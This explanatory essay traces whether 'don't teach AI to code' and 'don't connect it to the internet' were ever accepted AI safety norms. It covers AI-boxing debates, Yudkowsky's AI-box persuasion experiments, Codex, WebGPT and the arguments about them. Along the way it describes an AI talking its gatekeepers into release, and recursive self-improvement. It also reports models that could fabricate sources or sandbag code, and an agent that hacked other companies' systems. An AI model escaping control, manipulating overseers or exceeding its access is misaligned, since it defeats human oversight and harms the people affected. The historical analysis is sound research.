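# Were "don't connect it to the internet" and "don't teach it to code" ever real AI safety norms?

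## What did Max Tegmark say the rules were?

Max Tegmark said that AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from doing serious harm, had warned against teaching AI systems to write code and against connecting them to the internet, and that companies had done both anyway. Writers in the field had long asked what systems far more capable than today's should have access to and know how to do. These questions became practical after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from enormous collections of writing. By spring 2023, such models could write working computer programs, and some had begun to use the internet.

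Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of the best-selling book *Life 3.0* (2017). He co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in March 2023 published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their largest models for six months.

He set out the rules in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay that TIME published on 25 April 2023. In it he goes through common replies to warnings about AI and compares each to shrugging off an approaching asteroid. Against the reply that people have already taken all the necessary precautions, he offers a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. He presents it as a summary of "the conventional past wisdom on how to avoid an intelligence explosion", and gives a reason for each entry:

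- **Don't teach it to code.** Skill at programming makes recursive self-improvement easier, that is, AI doing the work of building better AI, which then does that work better still.
- **Don't connect it to the internet.** The AI should learn only what it needs in order to help people, and should not learn how to manipulate them or gain power.
- **Don't give it a public API.** An API is an interface through which outside programmers can build a model into their own software, and some of those programmers will mean harm.
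- **Don't start an arms race.** Competitors in a race put speed ahead of safety.

Industry has shown that it cannot regulate itself, Tegmark concludes, "by violating all of these rules".

The "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Tegmark quotes at length. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. The end point is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Tegmark grants that people have always used this year's technology to build next year's, but he argues that fewer and fewer humans take part until none do, and each round of improvement then takes weeks or hours instead of years. The only argument for the coding rule is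 that AI systems are software, so an AI that cannot program cannot do much of the work of improving them.

It is a reasonable case, but the question here is historical, and Tegmark offers very little historical evidence. He writes that a summary of past wisdom "might start like this". The essay is full of links, but none are attached to the list, and he names nobody who had laid down any of the four rules and no company that had accepted them. Readers still took the list as established fact. The newsletter essay *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* explains how people had already broken each of the four rules.

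### The Fridman interview

Tegmark had made the claim more strongly earlier that month, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the passage that circulates as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says that "a lot of safety researchers" have been warning "for many years" about the most dangerous things one can do with an AI. He first lists teaching it to write code, as the first step towards recursive self-improvement. He then lists connecting it to the internet, by which he means letting it go to websites, download things on its own and talk to people. He says "Oops" of each and adds that we've already done it.

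Tegmark names nobody for the coding rule. For the internet rule he names Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, but he cites a recent joke on Twitter. As Tegmark retells it, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers who had a really strong AI would obviously keep it in a box, off the internet, where they could study it. The joke is that developers now laugh and decide to make a chatbot. The retelling is loose, but on its most natural reading, Yudkowsky's critics were the ones who expected isolation, and they offered it as a reason not to worry. They were predicting what sensible developers would do, which is different from a safety researcher telling developers to do it.

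Tegmark attributes a third rule to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the only other researcher he credits with a rule. Tegmark said in the interview that Russell had argued for a while that nobody should let an AI learn human psychology, above all how to manipulate people. He gave the example that an AI can learn all it needs about curing cancer without reading Daniel Kahneman on cognitive biases. He thinks the algorithms that choose what people see on social media broke this rule years ago.

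The TIME list has no separate entry for Russell's rule. It includes the API and the arms race instead, and the worry about manipulation is now part of the reason for the internet rule. Because the entries changed within a month, the list looks like Tegmark's own compilation of things he had heard and read rather than a code the field had written down. It could still be right, since there could be several good ways to summarize scattered advice, but each entry needs its own evidence.

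The rules were for "really strong AI", so OpenAI could say it had not yet broken them. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was among the most capable models at the time, but Tegmark told Fridman that it was not what terrified him and called it "a baby technology". Fridman brought up the policy of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which was to release often while the systems are still weak, learn from the releases, and halt at signs of human-level intelligence. Tegmark did not believe the halt would come, because commercial pressure was already pushing company heads to go faster than they liked. He may well have been right, but a developer who held Altman's view could still accept both rules for some later, stronger AI and sell a chatbot that writes code in the meantime.

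### What "norm" and "internet" mean here

Tegmark's phrases point to three kinds of norm. If safety researchers had been "saying" something for years, they were giving *advice*, and there should be a written record of it. "Conventional wisdom" suggests an *expectation* shared across the field, whether or not anyone wrote it down. And companies can "violate" a voluntary rule, in the ordinary sense, only if they had made a *commitment* to follow it. Proof that one of these existed doesn't prove that another did, since a researcher can give advice that no developer hears, and a whole field can expect a precaution that no company has promised to take.

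"Internet access" needs the same care, because it covers three things that a model may have separately:

- It can learn from text that its developers have collected from the web.
- It can read live pages while it answers a question.
- It can act on outside systems, for instance by sending messages, filling in forms or running programs on other machines.

An AI that pursues a task through a series of such actions of its own is an agent.

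Tegmark's reason in TIME is to limit what the AI learns about people and power. In the interview, he talks about visiting sites, downloading and conversation, which involve live reading and action. The main concern in the older literature on isolating AI was what a system could reach and do. The standard proposal was boxing, or keeping an AI in a closed computer system with few, guarded channels to the outside. The strictest way to cut a box off from the internet is an air gap, meaning the computer has no network connection to it. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that keeps a program from reaching other systems, even if the machine underneath is online.

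None of these devices controls what an AI has learned. A lab can copy half the web onto a disk and train a model on it in a sealed room. The model would have no internet connection but could still know a great deal about manipulating people. By the reason Tegmark gave in TIME, then, every large language model trained on web text would have broken the rule, long before anyone gave one a browser. If the rule only limits what an AI can reach, it would have allowed all of these models as long as they stayed isolated. Tegmark does not separate the two readings, and the date of the violation depends heavily on which one is used.

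### Prometheus

Tegmark had already imagined a sealed-off AI in the short story that opens *Life 3.0*. The magazine Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus and sets out to take over the world with it, for what the members regard as idealistic reasons.

The Omegas are very careful about the internet. Prometheus runs in a locked room with no connection, and its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer the team controls. To run its programs on rented cloud machines, the Omegas put each program inside a virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer) that they call Pandora's Box. For an audio transcription job, one sound file goes in and one text document comes out, after which the box wipes its own memory and reinstalls the software from scratch. The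 team considers selling computer games, which would be very profitable, but decides against it because games need full access to the player's hardware. Later it refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly.

The team has no such qualms about code. Tegmark writes that they worked hard to make Prometheus outstanding at a single skill, "programming AI systems". They chose it because they believed Good's argument and wanted to start the intelligence explosion. They launch at nine on a Friday morning. By ten Prometheus has finished its first redesign of itself, and by two in the afternoon version 5.0 has far exceeded their benchmarks. The team's cybersecurity specialist raises an alarm about running Prometheus's programs on connected machines, but nobody in the story objects to Prometheus being able to write them.

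The Omegas also keep a local copy of much of the web for Prometheus to learn from, including Wikipedia, Twitter and much of Facebook. So they follow the internet rule only by limiting what Prometheus can reach, and ignore the reason Tegmark would later give for it. The story shows that this reason has some force, because Prometheus doesn't have to break out to influence the public. It studies people's tastes and beliefs, and the Omegas publish the films, news and online courses it designs to move public opinion.

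The story is modest evidence that isolation was a familiar idea by 2017, and slightly weaker evidence that the coding rule was not, which counts against the 2023 claim. Tegmark wrote the Omegas as people who "play it safe" and go to great lengths to confine their AI. They treat isolation as the obvious precaution but never consider limiting the AI's ability to program. If "don't teach it to code" had been conventional wisdom by then, some character would probably have noticed that the team was breaking it. But this is one piece of fiction, and its heroes want the intelligence explosion that the rules are meant to prevent. The plot also fits the reasoning behind the coding rule, since teaching the AI to program sets off the explosion.

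### Where Tegmark stands now

Since 2023 Tegmark has worked on getting AI to write code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, tests whether language models can write programs and prove them correct. A person writes a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. The model then writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, simple checker checks the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models of 2025 succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

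In a short talk on this work, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks. The networks would instead learn useful algorithms and write them out as verified software, and people would use only the software. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then check the code, rather than put him in the rocket to steer. The Omegas stayed out of the software business because they could not tell what a complicated program by Prometheus would do. The plan addresses that problem too, but a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify.

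In September 2023, less than five months after Tegmark listed "Don't teach it to code" in TIME, he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a paper on provably safe systems. The education writer Stephen Downes summarized its approach as less about the AI itself than about its output, with a proof that the generated code meets a specification.

Applying the rule only to AI that people deploy, and keeping these networks in the lab, would not reconcile the two. I. J. Good's argument concerns self-improvement, which happens in the lab before any release, and a network good enough to write verified rocket software is good enough to help write its successor. The evaluation group METR has since estimated, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in one year as would earlier have taken two, and that AI help with coding explains 80%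 of the speed-up. Salvaggio (2026) reports the estimate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and adds that Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the most useful evidence. Even so, the danger Tegmark described in 2023 looks real. He still accepts it as a reason for the coding rule, but he has given up the rule, and proving programs correct does nothing to remove the danger.

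Tegmark now wants a direct ban on AI improving itself, a red line "that nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement". He called for it in July 2026 in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had hacked into other companies' systems. AI is getting "particularly good at writing programs", he said, which is why companies are trying so hard to have it improve itself. He also asked for safety standards that companies must meet before they release a product, as restaurants and drug makers must. Rules on release would not stop a lab from improving its models in private, so he needs both.

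Where the red line falls is less clear. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that some companies use that term for any contribution by AI to a better model, and others only for a process with no humans in it. By the wider definition, the industry crossed the line years ago, when programmers began using one generation of models to write code for the next. Tegmark's example of "full" self-improvement is pressing a button and coming back to find that ChatGPT-7 has built ChatGPT-8. He did not say how much human work would have to remain for a lab to avoid crossing the line, which makes his rule harder to check than a rule against teaching AI to code would have been.

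## Did AI safety writers advise isolation, or advise against teaching AI to code?

Writers on AI safety had debated isolation for decades before 2021. Several recommended it, usually while warning that it would not contain a superintelligence for long. Advice against teaching AI to code has no comparable history. None of the writers discussed below gave it, and one of the most influential set out to build an AI that would program extremely well.

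### The argument over boxes

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed confining machines smarter than people, so that people could examine the machines' results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), mainly to reject it. He considered the easy case, a mind like ours that merely runs faster, and asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of helpful advice that would also set him free.

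Vinge was just as doubtful about building rules into the AI's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI less capable than one without them, so competition would favor the dangerous version. He also thought that laws and customs against advances in automation would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". So by 1993 a prominent writer had already considered whether a norm could hold back AI and decided that it couldn't.

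The philosopher David Chalmers came to a more mixed conclusion in 2010. He suggested creating the first human-level AIs inside simulated worlds, where they could do as they liked without acting on ours, while researchers watched to see whether they were benign. Ideally nothing would get out of the simulation, and he called this a leakproof singularity. He then argued that the ideal is out of reach. His reasoning, with Vinge's, is the core of the case against boxing:

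1. A box protects people only as far as it limits what comes out.
2. What comes out is also what makes the AI useful. An AI that nobody can even observe is safe but pointless.
3. So somebody has to read the output, and the people in charge can always decide to give the AI more access.
4. An AI that understands people well enough can persuade them to do so.

So a box is only about as strong as its keepers' judgment, even with better locks. But this argument is much weaker against an AI that is no more persuasive than a person. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, but that isolating earlier systems could reasonably give researchers at least an initial period of safe observation. He concluded that people should certainly build AI in virtual worlds.

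Later writers have tended to remember the doubts about confining AI more than the advice to isolate it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier review on the "general consensus" among researchers that nobody can keep an AI confined. The review's example is Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless" but recommended isolation shortly afterwards.

Chalmers also summed up his advice in maxims, which include creating AI in virtual worlds, giving it no means of leaving them, and minimizing input. He advised against talking to the AI or giving it information about us, because an AI that has read human texts can work out a good deal of human psychology. This advice is a precedent for Tegmark's internet rule and for the reason he gave in TIME, and it too would count against training a model on web text.

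### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiments in 2002 to test whether talk alone could get an AI released. People kept telling him that sealed hardware would be enough to contain an AI, because its guard could always say no. He offered them a bet. In a private text chat lasting at least two hours, he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper held out.

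After two runs he published a full set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or any other real-world inducement. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI, not if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The players may reveal who won, but never what they said.

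Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Yudkowsky got out both times, as he recounts in his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He later played three more games against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He got out in the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

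Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Because of the secrecy, nobody can check what persuaded the three gatekeepers who gave in, or judge whether it would work on a trained guard. Releasing a pretend AI harmed nobody and lost the gatekeeper money at most, so the stakes were far lower than with a real one. On the other hand, a human was playing the AI, and a superintelligence should do better. The first two gatekeepers had also been sure that nothing could persuade them, so the games do show that such confidence is unreliable. They are weaker evidence about a carefully designed containment arrangement. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, but told anyone who wanted to test them to do it themselves.

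### A proof that containment is impossible?

*On Controllability of AI* summarizes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that one kind of AI containment is impossible. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) could determine, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D would harm people. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so Harm would reveal, for every such T, whether it finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist, and neither can a container that depends on it to decide which programs are safe to run.

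The result is correct, but *On Controllability of AI* points out that it applies only to arbitrary programs, so it reveals little about any particular box. A container doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It could refuse to run anything that nobody has shown to be safe. It would then never let a harmful program through, but it would also refuse a great many useful ones. Chalmers had described the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness in ordinary language, and the theorem doesn't establish how bad the tradeoff is for the kind of AI that people actually build.

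### Isolation as an extra layer

Most people who worked on boxes in detail recommended them while accepting that they might fail. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harmful effects while humanity benefited from the superintelligence.

Some of the best-known AI safety researchers clearly advised isolating one kind of AI. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. They found the available ways of controlling it generally discouraging, and wrote that physical controls would not be enough to make an oracle safe but that developers should use them in every case. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) takes a similar view, treating limits on what an AI can do as a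 temporary help until its builders can give it the right motives.

By then the advice was common enough to appear in surveys. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They listed confinement among the most promising responses for the medium term, along with regulation, oracles, merging humans with machines and building weaknesses into an AI's motivation. For the long term, they put more hope in AI that learns human values or has a human-like design.

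In 2016, James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to build a container in which researchers could safely test an AGI whose abilities and motives they did not yet know. They listed what such a container would need, which existing security tools could help and where those tools were weak. Testing of this kind helps make sense of the claim that isolation gains time, since a delay is only valuable if somebody uses it to learn something.

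But a testing chamber is temporary by design. Chalmers, too, wanted researchers to remove the barriers in stages if the AI turned out well, first allowing limited communication and later connecting it to the outside world and giving it access to its own code. He therefore advised against connecting an AI until researchers had good reason to trust it. Tegmark's version in TIME has no such condition, although he may simply have left it out of a short list. The older advice also concerned AI at or above human level. It did not cover whether developers should isolate the much weaker systems of their own day, and at the time they had little reason to ask.

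### Did anyone advise against teaching AI to code?

I. J. Good made the argument behind the coding rule, but he did not draw the rule from it. In the 1965 passage, which Vinge quotes, Good adds one condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wanted a machine that was cooperative and excellent at designing machines, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

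Yudkowsky went further than Good and made programming skill the center of a plan. In writings from around 2001, he described a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite its own code, using each improvement to make the next. He suggested giving it a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision. He was already worried about what such an AI would want, and much of his work was about giving it good goals before it became powerful. But his plan required an AI that could program, which is awkward for Tegmark's claim. Yudkowsky is the one safety researcher Tegmark named for the internet rule, so we would expect him to have supported a coding rule early on if anyone did.

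Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI might cross a threshold of intelligence that lets it improve its own software faster and faster. They add that many AGIs would try to improve themselves even if their designers had not intended it, because being more capable helps with almost any goal. Yet limiting what an AI knows about programming is not among the responses they consider most promising.

Two ideas come fairly close:

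- Chalmers suggested that the first AIs should be strongly averse to creating successors, so that researchers could study each generation before allowing the next. He also wanted to hold back their access to their own code. These measures restrict what an AI wants to do or can reach, and a skilled programmer could satisfy both.
- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a method called "stunting", which means limiting an AI's mental abilities or the information it has. A ban on teaching it to code would be one form of stunting, but he presents the method in general terms and warns that an AI limited enough to be safe may not be much use.

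Chalmers also explains why the idea attracted so little interest. He considered AI with deliberately limited abilities, thought it might be a useful first step, and then set the subject aside. He thought it would be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually build AI with the full range of human abilities. Anyone who expects AI to become as generally able as a person will see little promise in a plan that depends on its never learning one particular skill.

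Tegmark called his list conventional wisdom, so the rule "don't teach it to code" should be easier to find than it is. It may well still appear in an old forum post or email.

The most likely explanation is that Tegmark turned a well-known warning into a rule. Many people did warn that an AI able to program could start an intelligence explosion. But "don't teach it to code" follows only if one also believes that the explosion would be bad, that developers can withhold the skill from an otherwise capable AI, and that withholding it would help even if a competitor didn't withhold it. Others who saw the danger disagreed about these points and favored different responses. Good wanted the explosion, provided the machine was docile. Yudkowsky wanted to start it with the right goals in place, and Chalmers wanted to slow it down. Vinge thought nobody could prevent it, and hoped to guide it by using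 computers to amplify human intelligence.

### The founding documents

Advice in papers about superintelligence could have become a shared commitment if developers had adopted it. The most obvious places to look for such a commitment are the documents that set out the field's aims between 2015 and 2018. Tegmark co-wrote one of these, and he and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute contributed to another.

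In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark write that if researchers have not solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, it may be useful to build "containers" for systems that could do harm in less controlled settings. They present this as a research question and don't advise anyone to keep an AI offline. They also ask how to verify that an AI stays safe as it modifies and improves itself, possibly many times. That question fits well with Tegmark's later work on proving AI-written programs correct, but not with a ban on AI that can program.

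*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, mattered more to people who were building AI at the time. Several of its authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. It describes five practical problems, including unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. It mentions isolation briefly, suggesting that a sandbox could keep an AI from tampering with its own reward signal. Neither of Tegmark's rules appears, though the paper would have been a natural place to mention them if researchers at these companies had generally accepted them.

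The Asilomar AI Principles are the best candidate for a real commitment. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute organized in January 2017, and the signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Under one of the 23 principles, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

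That principle addresses self-improving AI, the danger the coding rule is meant to prevent, but it allows developers to build such systems under strict controls. The principle does not mention isolation or teaching AI to program, though an air gap might well be one of those controls. Tegmark was at the center of the group that organized the principles, which made them the field's best opportunity to adopt his two rules, but they include neither.

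Tegmark's rule against an arms race has more written support. Another Asilomar principle says that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, more specifically commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter makes no similar promise about coding or the internet.

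### Who expected developers to keep AI offline?

People did expect AI to be isolated, though not always the people most worried about it. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says that the experiments began when yet another person asked him why researchers couldn't just build an AI and keep it isolated in the computer. The "standard reply", he says, is that humans are not secure systems. By the time he wrote up the rules, he would play only against people who advocated a box for containing superhuman AI and could not imagine being talked into opening it. In these exchanges, the optimists propose isolation and the safety researcher tells them not to rely on it. The joke that Tegmark retold in 2023 has the same two sides.

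The specialists were much less sure that anyone would follow their advice. Chalmers said it was far from clear that people could impose such constraints, because commercial, intellectual and military competition might push developers to ignore them. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future, noting that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. They also warned that rules might not work if AI developers privately thought the fears behind them were overblown.

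## How did language models get code and web access, and who objected?

OpenAI introduced a model trained to write programs in July 2021 and one that browsed the live web that December. Its papers on the two models discussed the risks. They did not treat coding as a skill to withhold, but they said developers would need better evidence of safety before giving stronger models web access. Some people working on AI safety objected, mostly to the web access and rarely to the coding.

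### GPT-3 and Codex

Language models first learned to code as a by-product. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had learned from large collections of web text. OpenAI had not specifically trained it to program, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that it could write simple Python programs from a description.

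Web text includes a lot of code, in tutorials, manuals and forum answers. A model that learns to predict the text learns to predict the code too, so there was no separate coding step for OpenAI to skip. To keep the model from learning to code at all, OpenAI would have had to remove the code from the training data, and probably many of the explanations around it.

Keeping a model bad at programming would have been much easier. GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters solved almost none of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues gave them. GPT-J, a model half that size from another group, solved 11.4%. Its training data was 8% code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. At that scale, most of the skill came from data that somebody had chosen to include.

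OpenAI chose to include far more code in its training data. Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and trained GPT models on the result. They called the trained models Codex. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type.

Codex was tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems written by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs it on an average of 7.7 checks. The answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

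The researchers also measured how often at least one of *k* attempts would succeed. They had the model write *n* = 200 answers to each problem and counted the number *c* that passed. The chance that *k* answers picked at random include a correct one is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a single attempt, this is just the share of answers that passed. The score is the average over all problems.

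The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and over 70% with a hundred attempts. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised these figures to 37.7% and 77.5%. Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to do better than Codex. When the model was given a chain of simple instructions, each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two or three.

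OpenAI's researchers ran the programs that Codex wrote in a sandbox, behind a firewall that blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment. They did this for ordinary computer security reasons, because generated programs are often wrong and some of the public code on GitHub is malicious. They were not worried that Codex itself would try to get out.

Chen and colleagues also published a hazard analysis covering seven risk areas: overreliance on faulty code, misalignment (a model failing to do what its user wants although it could), bias, jobs, security, energy use and the law. The part on misalignment is the closest to Tegmark's concerns. When a user's code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with the size of the model. They warned that a much stronger model might write code that looks good on careful inspection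 but does something harmful. AI that improves itself, Tegmark's reason for the coding rule, is not among the seven areas. The "norm" they hoped to encourage was analyzing the impact of major machine learning projects in detail.

If there had been a rule against teaching AI to code, the people who wrote this paper would probably have known of it. They included Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the Asilomar principles; and Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend. They needn't have agreed with the rule, but the paper has a long section on hazards, and one would expect them to mention the rule there and explain why they were setting it aside.

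### WebGPT

Five months later, OpenAI gave a model access to the live web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching and browsing. At each step, the model received a text summary that included the question and part of the current page, then issued one command, such as running a Bing search, clicking a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. The system carried out the command and updated the summary. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote an answer from the quotations it had saved.

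The model learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT answered each question 64 times and kept the answer with the highest predicted rating. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over Reddit's top-voted answers.

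Nakano and colleagues wrote that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human had demonstrated this, a model that happened to do it in training would probably learn to repeat it. They thought the actual risk was very low, because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to find a way around those limits.

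The WebGPT paper cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the risks of stronger models, and said that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof" that giving them web access is safe, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it exploits its access.

This is real written advice about the internet from people building the technology, but it is conditional. They did not think connecting GPT-3 broke a rule, because the rule they had in mind was for later models. Chalmers's earlier advice was stricter, since he wanted the evidence before any connection.

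Facebook's AI researchers had given a chatbot a search engine about six months before WebGPT, although their system received only the documents that a search returned and could not click on links. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, a reader of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked whether this counted as letting an AI out of the box. One reply was that OpenAI had no AGI to let out. Another was that WebGPT showed that the organizations likely to build AGI don't practice boxing. So at least some readers recognized the old idea and saw that developers were not following it.

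### Should weak models stay offline?

The fullest argument over WebGPT took place on LessWrong in 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected to the direction of the research, though he did not think that connecting GPT-3 was dangerous. He argued that training a model on the live internet rewards it for acting independently where its actions can have permanent effects that people can't easily supervise. He thought the research would mainly encourage others to do the same with stronger models, and that OpenAI, as a leading developer, should set an example by taking the obvious precautions, including boxing. He accepted that it could be worth looking for dangerous behavior early, but only with strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop.

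The description of WebGPT as reinforcement learning on the internet was a little unfair. Nakano and colleagues did try reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but the best version of WebGPT didn't use it. Habryka's argument is about what later developers would do, so it doesn't depend on how WebGPT was trained.

Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project, had already answered a similar objection in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He argued that as AI improves, it needs less and less access to the outside world to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make much difference, and those would hinder research too much. He also argued that studying weak models with outside access exposes problems while mistakes do little harm, and gives developers practice at judging risks. Hilton saw one possible "bright line" at training models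 for tasks that require real-world side effects, and he advised careful thought before crossing it.

Habryka replied that if a little access is enough for a capable AI to do great harm, the natural conclusion is to restrict access more. Hilton's argument seems to confuse a precaution being expensive with its being unnecessary. But Hilton had also considered the period when isolation would matter most, when AI is strong enough to cause serious damage but still too weak to escape a sandbox. He wasn't persuaded that precedents set now would make that period more dangerous. Habryka thought most practical alignment plans depended on getting through such a period.

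Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made the strongest case against isolation. He and another researcher, Beth Barnes, had suggested the WebGPT project. He argued that developers can make an AI more useful by making it smarter or by giving it better tools, and that making it smarter is much more dangerous. A weaker model with a browser may do the same work as a smarter model without one, and he preferred the weaker model. He also argued that an AI clever enough to be a threat online would probably find a way to be a threat offline. He thought a norm of isolation might do harm if it led people to trust powerful AIs because they were isolated.

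Christiano said that the WebGPT team had asked him early on whether the risks were significant, and that better arguments would probably have stopped the project. He also asked for a link to anyone who had argued that keeping AI off the internet is useful for safety. The older literature did contain such arguments, mostly about much stronger AI, but Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, evidently did not think he was arguing against an accepted rule. Another participant could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing.

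Later events gave each side some support. In March 2023 OpenAI named WebGPT among the inspirations for ChatGPT's browser, which is roughly the sequence Habryka had feared. Several other companies had also worked on web-searching models, however. Christiano and Hilton could point to what testers learned from connecting models while they were still fairly weak. I think Habryka was right that the precedent mattered, and Christiano was right that a ban on browsing would have been a poor substitute for limits on how capable the models became.

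Other disputes about OpenAI at the time concerned the speed of AI development. In the comments on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a former employee wrote that plenty of safety-focused colleagues had pushed back on decisions that accelerated AI, and that this disagreement had contributed to many people leaving.

### Spring 2023

Microsoft launched a chatbot with live search in Bing on 7 February 2023. ChatGPT had no web access at the time. The programmer Simon Willison explained on 10 March in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (2023) that people often thought it did, because it would describe web pages it had never opened.

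GPT-4 followed on 14 March. It solved 67.0% of the HumanEval problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A quarter of the problems were in its training data, but it did almost as well on the rest. GPT-4 was a general model, yet it scored more than twice as high as Codex, which OpenAI had built less than two years earlier specifically to write code. In the report's system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI mentions web browsing and coding help as everyday uses of language models.

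OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources. ARC put the model in a loop that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could make more money and set up more copies. The model was not effective at this.

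Some LessWrong readers were angrier about the test than about Microsoft's product. One wrote that ARC should meet a higher standard than Microsoft because people in AI safety had spent decades arguing about these dangers. The same reader accused ARC of not taking security seriously. These complaints are some of the better evidence for a shared expectation, but one about how safety researchers should behave. On 17 March, ARC published more information about its tests in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

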